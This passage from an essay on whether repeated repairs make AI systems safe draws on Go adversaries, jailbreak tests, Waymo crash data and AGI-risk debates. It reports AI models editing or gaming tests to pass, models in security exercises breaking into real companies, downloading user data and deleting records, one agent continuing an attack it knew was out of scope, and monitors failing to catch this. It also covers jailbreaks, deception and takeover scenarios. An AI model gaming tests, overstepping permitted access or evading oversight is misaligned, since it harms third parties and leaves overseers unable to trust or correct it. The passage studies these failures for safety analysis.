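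Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that played only against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary could use the copy's network to predict its replies but couldn't see inside it. Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used, a few enemy stones inside KataGo's territory were enough to make that territory worthless. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so it is debatable how serious this failure was.

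The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Amateurs can beat this adversary, but experts who copied its strategy beat KataGo without a computer's help.

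The rule about passing closed one loophole completely, as the repair to the Needham-Schroeder protocol did. None of the new adversary's wins used the old trick. Nobody has found an equally short rule for rings, so KataGo's developers tried to remove that weakness through training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo practised from hand-picked positions. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first) began with rings already on the board.
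- KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then looked for a new way to win.
- A new program used a different kind of network. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and some people blamed this for its trouble with large rings. The replacement, a vision transformer, can relate distant points directly.

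| Defence | Losses to earlier adversaries | Losses to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions | None to the original adversary | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's training on hand-picked positions gives the clearest evidence of whether repeated repairs eventually eliminate weaknesses. At 4,096 visits, a new adversary won 47% of games against the KataGo of May 2023. Another won 65% against the version of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the second adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from the latest attacks, but another new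 adversary won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, also at 65,536 visits. The adversaries were trained differently, so these figures don't show that KataGo was getting worse, but they also don't suggest that it was running out of weaknesses.

One adversary found a loophole that did not involve rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where it could normally capture one in return, but the rule against repetition made that capture illegal. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, eight times as many as the program needs to be superhuman. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The rule rarely matters in ordinary games, so the network had learned to ignore it.

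The nine rounds of training did more to increase the computing needed for an attack. A separately trained adversary beat the final program in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing spent on training that program. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and further training had stopped helping. The original adversary had won 97% at that level against an undefended KataGo. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries also used 18 times as much computing as the training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so a program trained against enough different attacks might eventually become robust.

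Wu, KataGo's developer, is less hopeful that examples alone will be enough. Rings differ in their size, the empty points they enclose, the groups they are fighting and how soon either side can capture the other. Each of these differences multiplies the number of combinations, as each added sensor does on a washing machine. Self-play covers ordinary fights well but seldom produces rings. What the network learns about one kind of ring also carries over poorly to others, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few examples. In an interview for the podcast *All Things Go*, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu estimates that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its old problem positions correctly, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".

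A later design looks better, though on an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates layers of the two kinds. In 720 games that started with a ring on the board, this mixed network lost to the original adversary 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a network of the older kind. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and earlier defences had also looked strong until someone trained new adversaries against them.

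The adversaries could practise without limit against an opponent that never changed, which an attacker might not be able to do elsewhere. A program that kept learning from its defeats would be a harder target. Even so, Go is a favourable case for the defence, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and KataGo was already far better than people at the game.

### Reward hacking in programming tasks

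KataGo's opponents deliberately looked for its weaknesses, whereas in reward hacking a model exploits a weakness in the task it was given. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that imperfect rewards often make this possible, but not how often a model will do it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often AI models exploit the tests in programming tasks. They changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests, for example by editing them or writing code that recognised them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects.

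Several countermeasures reduced the cheating. When the models could stop and report a problem with the tests, GPT-5's cheating rate on another version of these tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. A strict instruction not to work around the tests reduced GPT-5's rate on short exercises from more than 85% to about 1%, but reduced it much less on the tasks from real projects. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating but also made honest work harder, because programmers learn a lot from seeing which tests fail.

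In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a larger collection of other tasks, the rate was below 1%. The rate may have been higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the scoring program. Asking o3 to solve the problem in the intended way made almost no difference. Overall, changing what a model can see or do seems more dependable than telling it not to exploit the scoring.

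Developers have also reduced the behaviour through training. In the system card published with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 wrote code tailored to the tests 67% less often on average than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. This improvement may not continue. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance. A more capable model can find shortcuts that an earlier one missed, just as better tools found old flaws in Firefox, so the rate can rise again even if every earlier repair still works.

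### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for almost any harmful question in a given area, so it is far more useful to a criminal than a trick that works once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several developers, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards on questions about biological weapons, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

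So far, this supports the patching claim and shows real progress in making attacks harder, but many attackers could still manage seven hours of expert work. The institute also found that protection varied widely between developers and between kinds of harm. It was especially weak for models that anyone can download, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in protection seemed to come mainly from how much effort each company had put into defence.

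Anthropic has published test results for a set of filters it calls constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI models that read the user's prompts and the main model's answers, and block those that break written rules about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version and none found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and its resistance to attack came partly from refusing so much.

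Anthropic then built a version that people could use. In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though the filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of this system. For several days no one got through all eight levels, but four of the 339 participants eventually did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

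A third version followed in January 2026. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that this version wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and cost much less to run. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Safety and usefulness both improved despite the usual trade-off between them, which suggests that the early filters were well short of the best available. This result is consistent with Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters, which doesn't cover every model.

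These results probably show the defence at its best. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon, so a filter can be strict without annoying many users. Questions about computer security are harder to filter, because defenders and attackers often ask the same ones. The tests also had fixed lengths and ended before the models of late 2026 appeared. Like the Therac-25's harmless treatments, hours without a successful attack don't rule out a later failure, since later attackers may use methods that the testers didn't have.

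### Consistency on easy questions

Even without an adversary, a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Google researchers measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a test of 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

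The size of the drop indicates how consistent the errors are. Suppose a model gets 97% right on one try, which leaves about 16 questions wrong. If it always failed on those 16 and no others, a consistency requirement would leave its score at 97%. A score of 86% means that it failed at least once on about 76 questions, so on roughly 60 of them, whether it was right depended on chance or on the exact wording. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt would get all five attempts right about 86% of the time, because 0.97^5 is about 0.86.

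Errors that a model makes only some of the time are difficult to remove one by one, because a tester who sees a correct answer can't conclude that the model will give it again. An attacker can also exploit them by asking again or rephrasing the question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and don't show how badly it sometimes performs. Visual perception was the main weakness, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

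Because of how the questions were selected, the models scored lower than they would on typical easy questions. But 86% is still low for anything that has to work every time. An agent that needed 20 correct steps in a row, each with an independent 97% chance of success, would finish without an error only about 54% of the time.

### Four test incidents at Anthropic

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Of these companies, Anthropic has published the most detailed analysis of its own cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases, and a wider search in August found a fourth from January. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as severe.

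All four happened in exercises, built by an outside partner, in which a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

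The open connection was a loophole in the test. A straightforward fix is to cut the connection and check that it stays cut. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

The models' conduct is a separate matter, because a model that notices it is attacking a stranger's computer ought to stop:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
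|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | Investigated, decided it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it found out otherwise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
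| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks that the models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond finishing the exercise, so in this respect the models resembled the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards.

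The best evidence for the new view comes from reruns. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. It acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better to hints that it lacked permission, going ahead much less often when it received them.

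Newer models do better, but the problem isn't solved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

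Anthropic also tested whether its other layers of defence would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. The hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a filter on autonomous actions would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the systems were simulated.

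Isolation can't be the whole answer, because useful agents often need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic has since added tests for such behaviour. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and it thinks other gaps probably remain. METR is investigating the four incidents independently, which matters because nearly all the published analysis comes from Anthropic.

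### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. Its cars crash, so they are not foolproof. Human drivers crash too, so the practical question is whether Waymo's cars crash less often.

Waymo has published a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

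Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how it adjusted the human figures. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to include them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

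An independent study reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. The researchers judged case by case which of Waymo's many minor incidents were that serious. They also warned that the national reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet, partly because companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive.

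Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to support a firm conclusion about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Injuries are much more common, so the injury data support a firmer conclusion.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% after 170 million miles, and it was still 82% after 220 million and 271 million. Cumulative figures change slowly, but a 90% reduction over the last 100 million miles would have raised the total to about 85%. The reduction in serious crashes did rise slightly, from 92% to 94% and then 95%. The injury figure may have stayed flat because Waymo keeps entering new areas, which bring new problems while engineers fix old ones. It may also be that better driving can't prevent some of the remaining crashes. In about half of the injury crashes,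 one vehicle ran into the back of another, and a taxi can do little about a driver behind it who fails to brake.

Waymo's freeway service has gone less smoothly. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that several cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its taxis kept serving city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

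These events hardly affect the 82% figure, because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on ordinary streets and excludes freeways. They show that while Waymo works on a repair, it limits the damage by keeping its cars off the roads where they have had trouble. It can also change the software in every car, but a fault in that software can affect the whole fleet. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

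## Arguments from engineering history to AI

After the trouble on California's freeways, Waymo could take its cars off them and work on a repair. Some people expect that the developers of a much more capable AI won't have that chance, and they cite the record of engineering as a reason not to build one. The LessWrong post *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?* sets out the case in numbered steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and an AI is "aligned" if it acts as people intend.

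1. Building an aligned AGI is a large engineering task.
2. People have never completed a large engineering task without at least one mistake.
3. An AGI with even one mistake in its alignment will be unaligned.
4. Given enough time, an unaligned AGI will do something that harms humanity's chances of survival.
5. People want to survive.
6. So people should not build an AGI until one of these premises changes.

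### From one mistake to failure

The second premise is a form of the record claim. One commenter distinguished launching satellites in general from launching a particular satellite. Engineers made mistakes while learning to launch satellites, but most individual launches had none. AI developers might similarly make their mistakes on earlier systems and correct them before they build an AGI. The poster offered to add "on the first attempt" to the premise. That version is easier to defend, but it matters only if developers get a single attempt.

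The poster came to agree that the third premise was the weakest. A commenter pointed out that neural networks often work well even when programmers have accidentally left something out, and that engineers in other fields don't treat one mistake as failure. The Therac-20, for example, stayed safe despite its editing error.

The argument uses "mistake" in two senses. In the second premise, it can mean any slip during a project, including the defects that seL4's developers found while working on their proof. In the third, it has to mean a flaw that survives into the finished system and defeats its purpose. Engineering history offers plenty of evidence that every large project has slips, but much less that every one has a flaw that serious. Aviation, which Perrow's theory classes as accident-prone, became far safer even though people kept making mistakes.

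Alignment could be an exception. Some people think an AI with values even 0.1% wrong would destroy almost everything people care about. If they are right, the third premise could be true of AGI even though it is false of aircraft. But the support for it would come from a disputed theory about values, not from the history of engineering.

Another commenter objected that the conclusion rests only on the risks of building AGI. Banning nuclear power because of rare accidents can mean burning more fossil fuel, and an AGI might help prevent other disasters, such as asteroid impacts. The poster replied that this benefit seemed very small next to the danger. That may be right, but the premises contain no comparison of the benefit and the danger, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

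### How reliable a system would have to be

Having given some ground on the third premise, the poster asked how much alignment would be enough. Suppose humanity wants a 50% chance of surviving ten years alongside a very powerful AI, and the AI avoids failure on any given day with probability x. Ten years contain about 3,652.5 days, so

x^3652.5 = 0.5, which gives x = 0.5^(1/3652.5) ≈ 0.99981.

The AI can therefore fail on about one day in 5,300. This calculation assumes that every failure is fatal, that the risk never changes, and that each day is independent of the others. Changing these assumptions makes a big difference:

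| Assumption | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The original calculation | 50% | 0.1% |
| People recover from 99% of failures | 99.3% | 93% |
| The daily risk halves every year | 87% | 87% |
| The daily risk rises by 20% every year | 17% | Almost zero |
| There is an even chance that the AI never fails, and otherwise it fails in the first year | 50% | 50% |

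Repairs can help people recover from failures and can prevent later ones. If people can recover from 99% of failures, the AI could fail about once every 53 days and still leave them a 50% chance of surviving the decade. If each repair also removes a cause of future failures, the daily risk falls. If that risk halves every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening stays below 100%, so the fourth premise is false in this case. A flawed system may never cause a disaster, however long it runs, if people improve it fast enough. But the risk could also rise, for example because the AI becomes more capable or controls more of the economy.

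The last row shows what can happen when days are not independent. The ten-year figure is the same as in the original calculation, but the hundred-year figure is about 500 times higher, because an AI that gets through the first year without failing never fails. In that case, a year without failure is very good evidence that the AI won't fail later. It would be much weaker evidence about an AI that behaved well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

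Failures can also be linked across copies. Consider a company that runs 1,000 copies, where a failure of any one is fatal. If the copies fail independently, each can fail on only about one day in 5.3 million. Copies that share a flaw may fail together. Days with any failure are then rarer, but people have to deal with 1,000 failures at once, which makes recovery less likely.

### The nearest plan still allowed

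One way to repair an AI is to forbid whatever it did wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, argues that this often leads an optimiser to the most similar plan that is still allowed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy.

At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that giving people heroin would raise its score. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They ban every drug on the official list, and it starts to design a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, directly or through others, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade them to take heroin. After they ban that too, it goes back to helping with the rubbish. Once it is so capable that nobody can change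 its goal against its will, it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

Suppose telling jokes scores 10 and a thousand harmful plans score between 50 and 100. Banning the highest-scoring plan leaves 999 that still score higher than telling jokes. The programmers need a ban that covers all thousand and any others the AI discovers later.

The problem arises only under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that if one plan is forbidden, a similar one will do just as well. Second, there must be too many possible plans for anyone to check. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can confirm that no other square has the same strategic value. Third, people must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess has a huge number of positions, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so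 nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning.

An early example is Eurisko, a program that exploited loopholes in the rules of a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The rules explicitly allowed the exchange, but other players had used it only in desperation. The organisers made the exchange slower from 1982. According to Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, the new rules introduced more loopholes than they removed. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

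Arbital's article recommends that developers list the kinds of plan an AI may use, rather than the kinds it may not. Railway interlocking works this way. But a list of everything a general assistant may do would either be very long or leave out much of what makes the assistant useful.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a design of this kind was hopeless but doubted that reasonable people would try to build it. He argued that if nobody can define a goal exactly, people should build a system that doesn't maximise an exactly defined goal. Yudkowsky expected the alternatives Christiano had in mind to end up maximising something too.

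Both have proved partly right. Developers don't train chatbots by writing a formula for happiness and adding exceptions. But they do use imperfect rewards, which some models have exploited, and new adversaries still beat the Go program KataGo after repeated repairs.

#### Learning from the bans

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI could learn the general rule behind a series of bans. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase, they forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. The robot should work out from the bans that it shouldn't break vases at all, without waiting for a ban on every colour. Even the first ban requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

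Armstrong hoped that an AI given a large enough set of bans could infer quite different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. The AI might instead learn to manipulate the people who issue the bans. A commenter explained why the method could work for vases and fail elsewhere. A system that prefers simple explanations will tend to learn "don't break vases" because it is a simpler rule than "don't break white vases". But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button.

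The first half of this proposal looks easier than it once did, because current language models often understand what a rule is for, even when its wording is vague. But a model can understand a rule and still not follow it, as the experiment with Llama-3.1-70B and the gold rings showed.

### Making the remaining loopholes harder to use

The blogger titotal noticed that discussions of AI risk often follow the pattern of the heroin story. A newcomer proposes a safe goal, somebody finds a loophole that would let the AI kill everyone, and the newcomer adds a constraint. After a few rounds, the newcomer gives up and concludes that no goal is safe. According to titotal, this conclusion depends on a hidden assumption, the "unbeatability hypothesis", that the chance of a successful AI takeover stays above some high level however many constraints people add.

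If that is false, the exchange is a form of debugging. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of taking over, and each constraint removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Forty-four constraints would bring the risk below 1%. The patching claim could still be true, since some loophole might always remain, but the AI would no longer be able to use that loophole.

The argument is that constraints can greatly increase the ability an AI needs to take over, just as broken legs would make it much harder for a trained runner to finish a marathon in under two hours. Less capable AIs are easier to build than more capable ones, so the first AGIs would probably not be capable enough to take over under such constraints.

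For an AI that makes paperclips, titotal proposes three kinds of constraint:

- A limit on the goal, so that the AI gains nothing by making more than a million paperclips or spending more than $10,000.
- A deadline of one year, so that a plan to gather power for decades is worthless.
- A rule that the AI's work counts for nothing if it causes anyone's death or substantially shortens people's lives.

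Each safeguard covers some of the gaps in the others. An AI with only a limited goal might hide for years to make sure nobody switched it off, but a deadline would rule this out. An AI with only a deadline might release a self-copying machine that carried on afterwards, but the machine would probably kill someone, so a ban on killing would probably rule it out.

The details can still contain loopholes. One version of the rule about deaths blocks any action with more than a 90% chance of killing someone, so an AI could take many actions that each had an 89% chance. Another check in titotal's proposal adds up the effects of everything the AI has done, which should catch this. But that check requires the AI to predict the indirect effects of its actions, which is much harder than counting paperclips.

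A commenter objected that tight constraints make an AI less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute can't plan far ahead, and one with only small goals can't solve a problem that nobody knows how to break into small parts. A developer with fewer scruples might then build something more capable. titotal replied that loose limits can also make a big difference. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly restrict a manufacturer, but it would remove most of what the AI could gain by taking over the world. This reply is convincing for paperclips, but less so for an AI that has to run a large company for decades, because long-term planning is the reason for using it.

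Another problem is giving an AI the intended goal. titotal acknowledges that an AI might tamper with the clock that measures its deadline, and that training might fail to instil the goal as written. Such a failure could defeat all the constraints at once, just as one error disabled both of Ariane 5's guidance computers. If training has a 10% chance of producing an AI with a different goal that would lead it to take over, adding constraints to the written goal can't bring the risk of takeover below 10%. The unbeatability hypothesis could then be true even if each constraint works on an AI that has it.

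As titotal shows, a list of loopholes doesn't prove that safety is impossible, but titotal doesn't show that the risk will fall far enough. Mozilla has a similar hope for Firefox, whose defects it says are finite. But Mozilla can inspect the code it is repairing, while AI developers have only limited ways to check what goal a model has learned.

### When repeated repair works

Most engineers improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong, and trying again. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that AI will probably not kill everyone if this process works for alignment, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the ways the process could fail.

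One possibility is a sudden jump in ability, so that the first dangerous system has to be right the first time. Another is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. But Wentworth thinks more ordinary problems are just as important.

Suppose a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. They may fix some errors, but they may also stop the program from reporting others, which customers will still encounter. Wentworth argues that training an AI on human ratings will similarly remove some problems and make others harder to see, because it rewards the AI for behaviour that looks good to its raters.

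People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real case of a hidden danger. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test couldn't show what decades of use would do to people's health.

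Finally, some goals are hard to measure. It is easy to tell which messages persuade Bob to vote for a candidate, but much harder to tell which ones help him decide whether he should. Repeated testing improves whatever people measure, so it may make messages more persuasive but less useful for deciding how to vote.

These examples show that the process can fail but not that it must, as the AI safety researcher Max Harms argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms imagines an AI about as capable as a large team of very clever people. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to be "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction and helps people find its faults. They control how many copies run, read its reasoning and set traps for bad behaviour. Harms thinks that building a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but doesn't see why failure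 would be certain.

Harms grouped Wentworth's problems into three and guessed, on the pessimistic side, that jumps in ability had a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception and hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what to aim for 70%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they are not, the same guesses could give a chance as high as 30% if the problems tended to occur together, or zero if at least one of them always occurred. Harms acknowledges that the guesses are very uncertain.

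In the comments, Wentworth objected that training on corrigible-looking answers doesn't directly select for a corrigible mind. An AI might get a better score by pretending to search its own reasoning for faults than by actually doing it. Harms compared the developers to a teacher who gives a student harder and harder algebra tests. No single test proves that the student understands algebra, but each pass is some evidence. Wentworth replied that in practice people often misunderstand how a test relates to what they care about, so they learn nothing from it or draw the wrong conclusion.

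Rerunning the Mythos 5 incident changed Anthropic's view of what had gone wrong, so behaviour can be informative. But the monitor that read the model's reasoning had missed the attack.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about alignment but doesn't claim it is impossible. In 2022 he wrote that people could probably manage it with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, or in about six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He also doesn't demand a perfect or provably safe system, and would accept a powerful AI that did a vital job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He worries that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

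Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into a "before", when an AI is too weak to defeat humanity and people can test and correct it, and an "after", when it could win and the methods that worked on the weaker AI have to keep working. They compare this to testing whether a man would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a town. If he behaved well while the townspeople could still remove him, that would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

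Space probes are an engineering example of systems that can't be fully tested before use, because nobody can fully reproduce the conditions of a mission on the ground. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) describes the Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. But Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a space agency can pay for another attempt.

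Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disagrees with the sharp division between before and after. In *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came back. This is a fair criticism of the examples as evidence about how often engineers fail, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a first attempt can fail for reasons no test revealed.

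Barak's main argument is that AI improves gradually and that people use each generation in the real world. If models were becoming more inclined to deceive people, some would do it badly and get caught, because current models aren't perfect at anything. He expects larger and larger harmful failures long before one that could kill everyone. Humanity might still ignore them all, but it would have had many chances to respond.

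Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can study and one that "kills the observer". Another commenter described the situation as a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. If each new generation of AI has a 95% chance of being safe, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten generations are all safe is about 60%. Barak in effect replies that the chances aren't independent, because developers learn from each generation before they build the next.

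How much they learn depends on whether the failures stay visible. A researcher who co-wrote a study that Barak cited warned that models are getting better at recognising tests, so the rate of observed misbehaviour could fall to zero while the underlying problem remains. The failures of 2026 were visible. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and found that one agent had recognised that the attack was outside its intended task. The agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This supports Barak's prediction that smaller failures will come first, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who also expects weaker systems to fail in ways that people can study.

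Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that Yudkowsky often confuses two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can't learn anything useful from experiments before then. For example, researchers can study deception in weaker models and keep training a model as it gradually becomes more capable. Training also rewards impressive results, so it would tend to favor an AI that showed its abilities over one that hid them. Commenters on *Irretrievability* later argued about whether Yudkowsky had confused the two claims.

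Christiano thinks the first critical try is a bigger problem for institutions than for science. When a bridge collapses, its builders have to change the design. But companies can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so they may go ahead even when researchers know the work isn't finished.

All of this becomes harder if progress is very fast, because developers have less time between generations. Christiano once thought the world economy would probably double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives this only a 40% chance.

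### Safety as continuing work

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, rejects the idea that alignment is a problem with a final solution. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, from November 2026, criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, for proposing that AI development stop until somebody has solved alignment. Großmann thinks this solution may never come, and that waiting for it could delay other measures people need now.

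Großmann first argues that nobody can specify a single, permanent target. People disagree about values, and their values change, partly because of AI. If widespread use of AI agents makes people more comfortable with giving them power, the standard for judging those agents will have shifted. Judging a system only by its results doesn't help. An AI that invented a useful technique in 2000 might have done exactly what people wanted, even if the technique caused serious harm decades later.

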